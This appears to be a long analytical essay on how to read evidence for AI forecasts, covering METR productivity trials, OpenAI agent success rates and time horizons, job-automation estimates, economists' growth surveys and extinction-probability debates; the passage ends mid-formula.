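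Even after the trial, the programmers mistakenly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged only the difference AI made, since their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). A survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them could therefore be wrong about whether AI saves any.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, but on artificial tasks.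 In the experiment with the larger effect, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and similar code had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

The trial also suggests one reason why benchmark scores overstate usefulness. In preliminary tests on the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Much of this code would pass an automatic test of whether it works, but the people who run the project would send it back.

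### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
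| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are speedups, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably helped more than the table suggests, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

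Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If she withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from a trial, AI saves only 5 hours on the remaining 70 tasks, and the measured saving is about 7%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

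METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps, but only very weak evidence of the actual amount. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable, but assumes that AI really saves a lot of time on the missing tasks. The programmers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, but they were wrong by 39 percentage points.

If the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, the bias will grow as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it. A forecaster who drew a trend through a series of such trials would underestimate how quickly AI was becoming useful. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would prevent people from withholding any but would make the work less realistic. It could also assign AI by person instead of by task, though the keenest users would probably still refuse to take part because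 they might be put in the group without it.

### Counting code

Another approach is to count what programmers produce in their normal jobs, which allows much larger samples. In a 2026 field study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that AI was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, also in 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases (published versions of a program) by only 30%.

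If a project's coding activity rises by 180% and its releases by 30%, each release involves about 2.2 times as much activity as before (2.8 / 1.3). Some of the extra activity may improve the releases, and some may be unnecessary or waiting for people to review it and decide what to publish. A forecaster who predicts AI's effect on software from coding activity would expect a gain six times as large as one who uses releases.

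Becker and colleagues also note that such counts can rise without programmers getting more done. AI can make code longer without making it do more, and a programmer can double her pull requests by splitting each one in two. Earlier field studies found that AI increased programmers' output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for a task of the same expected length. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour (1.47 / 1.19). A study that measured productivity by lines per hour would therefore have reported a gain, even though tasks took longer on average.

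Even so, a very large increase in code is hard to dismiss. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. He notes that some colleagues disagree.

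A simple formula from economics shows why eight times as much code means much less than eight times as much research. Suppose that

research output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of coding, between 0 and 1. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. That is 2.8 if coding counts for half and 2 if it counts for a third. If the new code is also twice as long as it needs to be, the effective increase is fourfold, and the results fall to 2 and 1.6. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, such as good ideas and computing power. If it can't, output rises by less.

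### What agents finish at OpenAI

AI companies can also record how agents perform on work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) was the first detailed record of this kind. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The record excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

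The company published an update to *Research acceleration* in November with newer data on what agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are far more realistic than benchmark results, because somebody at OpenAI needed each task done. They are also much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, yet OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

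Results vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that success rates between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

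The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, agents would succeed at 52% of them. If monitoring fell to 30% of the tasks and writing code rose to 70%, the success rate would fall to 41%, even though the agents hadn't changed. A shift toward monitoring would look like progress. OpenAI warns that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

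OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition requires only that the intern work "under human direction" and sets no minimum success rate, so the claim can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. A forecaster who predicted such an intern by September 2026 would have been right by this definition, but wrong if the intern had to succeed unaided most of the time.

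METR's logistic curve can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges, and draws the curve through both points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

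Each month's curve is imprecise because it is drawn through only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks much shorter than any used to draw it. But the two rows differ greatly. The 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that influential forecasts are badly wrong, relying mainly on the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. He estimates this horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a chart of its agents' success when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose more slowly than forecast from June to October.

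The multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Naam gets these horizons from a rule of thumb, not METR measurements. The rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that horizon instead, the gaps are 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These gaps may be too low because the newer models are probably better than Mythos, but about half of the original gap at OpenAI depends on extending the rule beyond METR's measurements.

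Differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate human working time could account for much of the rest of the gap. METR's testers don't know the code and, according to a researcher at METR, are slower than engineers at leading AI companies. Naam says the difference between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field was thought to be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, a task it records as 16 minutes might take METR's testers an hour or two. A threefold difference in speed would reduce the 15-fold gap to fivefold, and a tenfold difference would nearly close it. If the classifier instead estimates how long an ordinary programmer would take, no such correction is needed.

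Some requests are too vague for anyone to complete, or fail because a tool breaks. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to these. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, an agent that completed 80% of the others would succeed at only 72% overall. On the October curve, agents reach 72% on tasks of 32 minutes, so allowing for the impossible tasks would double the 80% horizon. Naam has already raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for such problems and says that uncertainty about their size doesn't change his conclusions much. (It is a coincidence that his estimate matches the 16 minutes in the table, which includes no such correction.)

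Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices could make the agents' 80% horizon look too short or too long. A researcher is unlikely to hand over an ordinary five-minute job if describing it and checking the result would take her as long as doing it. The short tasks that agents get may therefore be unusually awkward, which would make the horizon look too short. But researchers also learn what agents can't do and stop giving them those tasks, which removes failures from the record. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time. If those tasks were also harder than earlier ones of the same length, the record understates how much the agents improved.

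Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to test with data from different dates, because OpenAI changed its method between September and November. A trend across both sets of results would partly reflect that change. The November update has a longer series, so comparisons within it are safer. Google published data for only one period, which can't show a trend.

The curve may also make growth at 80% look slower than it was. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour ones. Because agents improved more on the longer tasks, the curve became flatter, which held down its estimate for short tasks. The researcher at METR warns of the same problem with METR's horizons. Better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure. Counting successes directly on tasks of a few minutes would avoid this problem.

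A forecast depends heavily on whether it uses a 50% or an 80% success rate. If the 80% horizon doubled every 19 months from 16 minutes in October 2026, agents would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2034. If it doubled every five months, like the 50% horizon, they would do so in late 2028.

How people use the agents determines which of the two is more relevant. A company that wants agents to work without supervision needs high reliability, and an agent that fails one short task in five falls far short of that. A researcher who runs several agents at once and can quickly see which have succeeded may benefit greatly from a 46% success rate. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. This suggests OpenAI finds them valuable, though providing them costs the company less than the list price.

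Naam's data are evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can give an agent without supervision. They don't refute any claim that METR or the AI 2027 forecasters made about today's agents because, as Naam acknowledges, METR understood the gap between its tasks and real ones, and the forecasters had written that it could be large.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that agents can speed up research even though they often fail. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company, according to Infobae. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that the company's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, which its own team had not expected.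 Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He also objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

By contrast, Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it. The two companies may really differ, or METR and Google may have applied different standards. Either way, forecasters shouldn't assume that what happens at one leading company is happening at all of them.

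### The age of field evidence

Testers can run a benchmark within days of a model's release, but an experiment on people takes months to plan, run and publish, and by then the models it tests may be out of date. METR published its first programmer trial unusually fast, in July 2025, a month after collecting the last data. In late 2026, people were still citing the trial's finding of a 19% slowdown, though the tools it tested were well over a year old.

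In a randomized trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory work in biology. They published the results in February 2026. On the trial's main measure, novices with AI did not do significantly better than those without it. This result matters for forecasts of whether AI will help untrained people make biological weapons.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show that the models made no difference, because the interval around the result is wide. A trial of 153 people can establish little when success is rare. Suppose the two groups were about equal in size and five people in each completed the work. The best estimate would be that AI had no effect, but the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates would run from about 0.3 to 3.3.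 AI could have more than tripled a novice's chance of success or cut it by 70%.

The trial also can't show how much later models help. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every T months, then over a delay of d months it grows by a factor of

2^(d / T)

The trial's models were about eight months old when Hong and colleagues published. If time horizons double every four months, the best models by then had a time horizon four times as long. By the end of 2026, the trial's models are 18 months old, and at that rate the best models' time horizon is about 23 times as long as theirs. With a seven-month doubling time, it is about 6 times as long.

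A forecaster can't scale up the trial's result in proportion to the 23-fold increase in time horizon. METR measures horizons mainly on software, and laboratory work also depends on steady hands and on noticing that something looks wrong, so better advice from a model might help a novice a great deal or hardly at all. The forecaster can treat the trial as evidence about models from mid-2025 and give a wider range for newer ones, with more of it on the side of greater help.

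Results from real work can go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded at 13% of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35% seven months later, though some of that rise may come from changes in the tasks. Seven months is fast for publishing academic research, so even a quickly published experiment from March would have reported the old rate.

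## Forecasts of jobs, growth and catastrophe

People who forecast AI's effects on a whole society have much less data than people who forecast AI models' test scores. A tester can ask a new model hundreds of questions in a day, then ask another model the same ones. But nobody can rerun a year of the US economy without AI to see the difference. Human extinction has never happened, so people who forecast it have no past cases to count.

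Suppose US growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and AI adds 0.5 points to the average. Even an economist who knew what average growth would have been without AI would need 36 years of data before the effect was twice as large as its standard error (1.5 / √36 = 0.25). Forecasters can't wait that long, so many start from existing information, such as descriptions of what workers do.

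### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

The best-known forecast of this kind is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, and matched it to 702 occupations with 138 million jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labeled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

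They then chose nine O*NET ratings for things they considered hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on how these ratings differed between the 1s and the 0s, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne tested the model on 100 random splits of the labels, each time fitting it to one half and predicting the other. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The score shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the model was fitted to and tested on the same group's opinions. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until somebody automates it.

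The model also contradicted some of the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the model gave restaurant servers a 94% chance of being automatable, though Frey and Osborne had labelled them safe. Surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, got 38%. Frey and Osborne intended the model to correct mistaken labels, but these occupations were supposed to be easy to label.

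The 47% counts every job in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 and none in other occupations, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs will disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs companies would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Their timeframe was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

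Many readers took it as a forecast of mass unemployment anyway. According to the New Statesman, a British magazine, one of the main designers of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income trial cited the study.

### From occupations to individual jobs

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the same scores and used the same 70% threshold, but got a figure of 9% for the US because they assessed individual jobs instead of whole occupations. They used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores were related to these tasks and to other characteristics, such as education and income, then predicted a score for each worker.

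The result is so different because people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne's model gives bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The model gives retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of them work with neither.

Some of the fall from 47% to 9% may come from the statistical method rather than from the work people do. With incomplete information, a model's predictions move toward the average, so they usually vary less than the scores used to fit it. Suppose half of workers score 90% and the other half 10%. The average is 50%, and half of the workers are above the threshold. If an imperfect model predicts 65% and 35% instead, the average is still 50%, but nobody is above the threshold.

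Both figures also depend on the same 70 labels. Arntz and colleagues had no new evidence about what machines could do, so if the labels overstated or understated it, the error would affect the 9% figure as well as the 47% figure.

Neither figure includes jobs that could disappear after only part of the work is automated. If software takes over 40% of the work of each of ten bookkeepers, their employer might keep only six, even though none of the ten jobs could be fully automated. The employer might also keep all ten and take on more clients. Forecasting employment requires predicting which of these will happen, and a list of tasks doesn't provide enough information to do that.

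### What happened to the jobs at risk

ITIF, a Washington think tank, noted in *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that the US had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and that unemployment was 3.7%. This is good evidence against the popular reading of the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses, but it doesn't test Frey and Osborne's scores, because total employment can grow while the occupations they rated as risky shrink.

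A better test is whether occupations at high risk of automation did worse than safer ones. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) makes this comparison in 21 countries, using the organization's later estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The risk scores were therefore useful for predicting which occupations would grow more slowly. They were little use for predicting total employment, because countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth.

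The OECD published its estimates in 2018, when most of the period was over, so this was only partly a forecast. There were also large exceptions. For example, food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk of the 38 occupations but the second-fastest growth.

A newer study gives weaker support for Frey and Osborne's scores. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the scores with US employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than low-risk occupations. Among the high-risk occupations, the number of telemarketers fell by 51%, but that of fashion and other models rose by 131%.

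Broady and colleagues gave each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people worked in it. Excluding just one unusual occupation, working as a model, would halve the average fall for the high-risk group. The remaining 35 occupations would show an average fall of about 6%, the same as the moderate-risk group. The high-risk average is therefore poor evidence about the risk scores, and the pandemic also disrupted employment during these years.

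The results also depend on how exposure is measured. Broady and colleagues also used scores based on what people successfully did with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, in 2024. These scores are high for writing, programming and customer service. Employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. A forecast of job losses based on these scores would have got the direction wrong, at least up to 2024.

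Frey and Osborne also considered many creative occupations relatively safe, because they expected originality to remain hard to automate for a decade or two. Language models can now do much of the work in these occupations. A forecast based on accurate job descriptions can therefore still be wrong, because the list of things machines can't do goes out of date.

### A jump in the adoption figures

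Statistics on how many companies use AI are more current, but the effect of rewording a survey question can be mistaken for a change in AI use. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau broadened the AI question in its business survey, and the share of businesses that reported using AI rose from about 10% to 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements might have answered no to a narrow question and yes to a broader one without using AI any differently.

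With the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. A forecaster who doesn't notice the change will see a rise from 10% to 22% and get a rate three times as high:

| Points used | Growth per month | Forecast two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (old question) to 22% (new question) | 1.5 points | 58% |
| 18% to 22% (new question only) | 0.5 points | 34% |

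Using logits keeps the forecast below 100% but makes the error worse. With logits, the joined series gives a forecast of 82% after two years, compared with 37% from the new question alone.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would smooth the line, but this assumes that the broader question would have raised the figures by the same factor in every earlier year. If early users mostly had AI in their main product and later ones mostly used chatbots for office work, the right multiplier would have changed over time. It is safest to calculate the trend only from answers to the new question, although eight months of data is little to base a two-year forecast on. The series also counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot each week the same as one that has automated its call center.

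### Are young workers already losing jobs?

The most disputed employment statistics are about people early in their careers. In a paper often called "Canaries", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after generative AI spread. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19%.

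The 19% figure is relative to employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations and grew by 10% elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Wu, by contrast, finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both results can be right. Suppose a fifth of people in their early twenties work in the most exposed occupations, and employment there falls by 19%. That affects 3.8% of the age group. If three-quarters of them find other work, unemployment in the group rises by only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary economic slowdown. Some of those who find other work may still end up in jobs that pay less or don't use their degrees.

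*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that make it less certain that AI caused the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

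Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are done on a computer and can be done from home. If companies find it harder to train beginners remotely, they may hire fewer of them and prefer people with experience. Hiring of beginners would then differ between exposed and unexposed occupations even if AI had no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily they can be done from home.

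Wage data are also inconclusive. In the Stanford data, wages rose in the exposed jobs while employment of young people fell, but average wages can rise without anyone getting a raise. If an employer pays a beginner $50,000 and a senior colleague $100,000, the average is $75,000. If the beginner leaves and nobody replaces her, the average rises to $100,000.

For now, the evidence that fewer young people are working in occupations exposed to AI is stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause. A forecaster who extends the move from 13% to 19% as a trend in AI's effect is assuming that AI caused it, which economists still dispute.

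### What economists expect by 2050

Models of AI's effect on growth differ even more than estimates of jobs at risk. Karger and colleagues' review cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. It also cites Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points. After ten years, AI would have raised productivity by 0.7% on Acemoglu's estimate and by between 5% and 14% on Aghion and Bunel's.

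These models also start from lists of tasks and rely on assumptions about how many of those tasks will be profitable to automate. Acemoglu thinks most of the exposed tasks are of low value or can't yet be automated reliably. Aghion and Bunel use estimates of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with additional software. If an exposure estimate is uncertain or out of date, a growth forecast based on it can be too.

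Karger and colleagues instead asked people for forecasts, in a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research also published. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists they invited completed the survey. But it took eight hours on average, so respondents had far more time to think than people answering AI Impacts' 15-minute questionnaire.

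Each participant gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely companies use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

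The median forecasts for annual US economic growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the overall and rapid ones. The differences add up over time. Compared with an economy that grows by 2.5% a year, one that grows by 3.5% is 21% larger after 20 years, and one that grows by 5.3% is 71% larger.

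The survey measured employment by the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. The economists' median forecasts for 2050, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, were 59.2% in the slow scenario, 57.0% in the moderate one and 55.0% in the rapid one. Much of the decline would happen without AI as the population ages. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists were very unsure about the rate in this scenario, with a range from 45.5% to 61%.

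### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Forecasters might differ because some expect more capable AI, or because they expect different economic effects from the same AI. Cunningham has argued that the main disagreement is about capabilities, but Karger and colleagues conclude that it is mostly about economics. According to a summary of their paper quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts.

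The calculation divides the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between scenarios + average variance within scenarios

If the rapid scenario has probability p and changes expected growth by d percentage points compared with the other scenarios, the part between scenarios is

p × (1 − p) × d²

This part is small because economists think rapid progress is unlikely and, even if it happens, expect it to change growth by less than the economy's usual ups and downs. For 2025–29, they forecast growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, which implies about 2.4% in the other scenarios. That makes d about 0.9, and with p at 0.14, the formula gives about 0.1. Their combined overall forecasts range from 0.7% at the 10th percentile to 4.6% at the 90th, which implies a total variance of about 2.2 if the distribution is bell-shaped. The scenarios therefore account for roughly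 5% of the variance.

The other 95% includes each person's own uncertainty about recessions, trade and everything else that affects growth, so it can't all be attributed to disagreement about the economics of AI. The scenarios also end in 2030, so two economists who both expect slow progress until then may still disagree about how capable AI will be in 2045. The calculation counts that disagreement as a difference within the scenario.

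Karger and colleagues' claim is more convincing when we compare AI specialists with economists. When both groups were told to assume the same rapid progress, the specialists forecast growth of 5.3% for 2045–49 and the economists 3.5%. That difference depends on how quickly companies and regulators would let capable systems do the work, and on whether the remaining human tasks would hold back growth, so better benchmarks can't resolve it.

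### Putting a number on extinction

Some forecasters also estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, that no validated method supports any of these estimates. They object to using the estimates to justify public policy, but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

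They consider three ways to support a probability. A forecaster can count how often similar events happened, as car insurers do with accidents. But the proposed comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are weak evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because physicists understand how asteroids move, but no such theory describes how advanced AI and society will interact.

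That leaves personal judgment, which is hard to check for an event like extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 5% chance gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, and one who gave it 0.4% gets 0.00002. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be able to score the forecasts. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose judgment is better either, since it had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

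Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI vary widely. In that tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16%, because some people gave very high figures. When the question covered only cases where people fail to control AI, the median was 10%, even though this narrower set of cases can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many of the numbers were rough impressions that depended on the wording.

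The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide what to do whether or not they have a good number. A policy that costs C and removes a share r of the risk is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of extinction and L is the value of what would be lost. Suppose a $10 billion safety program would remove 1% of the risk. If we value the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, the program is worth its cost when p is above about 0.03%. A government that understands this and rejects the program is acting as if p is lower, or as if the program won't work. Declining to state a probability doesn't avoid that judgment. It only makes the judgment harder for others to see and criticize.

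Governments also prepare for nuclear war without a validated estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nuclear weapons exist and armies have used them, whereas the danger from superintelligent AI is still speculative. They also argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. An unexplained estimate of 10% is not such a reason, even if the government has to make a decision.

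How much the unreliability matters depends on the cost of the policy. All the survey medians above are well over the 0.03% threshold for the $10 billion program, so its supporters don't need to know which is right, although the assumed 1% reduction in risk is also a guess. If a policy with the same effect cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be about 3%. The superforecasters' median is below that and the AI researchers' is above it, so the decision would depend on which group the government believed.

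## Statements and figures from interested parties

Some of the most useful figures for AI forecasts come from AI companies, because nobody else can produce them. For example, only Anthropic can count how much of its code AI writes or decide who sees the test scores of its unreleased models. Both the companies and their critics gain more from some results than from others.

Showing that an incentive has biased a figure requires comparing the figure with a better measurement, or comparing a series of forecasts with what happened.

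### Who gains from which error

| Party | Gains if AI looks more capable or important | Gains if AI looks less so |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investors, customers and recruits | Less scrutiny and fewer restrictions |
| Groups that warn of AI's dangers | Donations, attention and support for regulation | Good relations with companies that dislike alarming findings |
| Skeptical commentators | A more important subject to write about | Readers, and a reputation staked on AI disappointing people |
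| Consultancies | Clients who fear falling behind | Clients who have bought AI and can't make it pay |
| Professional forecasters | Demand for forecasts of a fast-changing world | Demand for human forecasters instead of AI ones |

Most of these parties have reasons to err in both directions. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors would like to hear that the company's models are improving quickly, but the same news could alarm regulators. Someone who knows only that Anthropic has a stake can't tell whether to adjust its figures up or down.

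People with a stake in AI can also be right. According to Todd, few people predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Incentives don't explain every disagreement. Todd and Naam both write newsletters that ask readers to subscribe, but Todd argues that nearly everyone underestimated AI, while Naam argues that influential forecasts overestimated it.

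### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its code base in May 2026. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code. Companies can count AI-written code in different ways, so these figures may not be comparable.

Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines for the core of a new feature, an AI system writes 300 lines of tests for it, and the programmer then rewrites half of those test lines. Her company could report that AI wrote 75% of the 400 lines if it counts everything the AI drafted, or 38% if it counts only the AI's lines that remain. Outsiders can't recalculate a company's figure using the other rule, because they can't see the code or the records of who wrote it.

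A high share also doesn't mean that people write less code than before. Anthropic's merged code increased eightfold, so if AI wrote 80% of the new total, people wrote 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much as before. If AI wrote 90%, they wrote 0.8 times as much, so "more than 80%" is consistent with either an increase or a decrease.

The share of code also does not show who chose what to build. A newer Anthropic index comes closer to measuring this. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings.

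If Claude really leads a share s of the work, the index will come out at

s × t + (1 − s) × f

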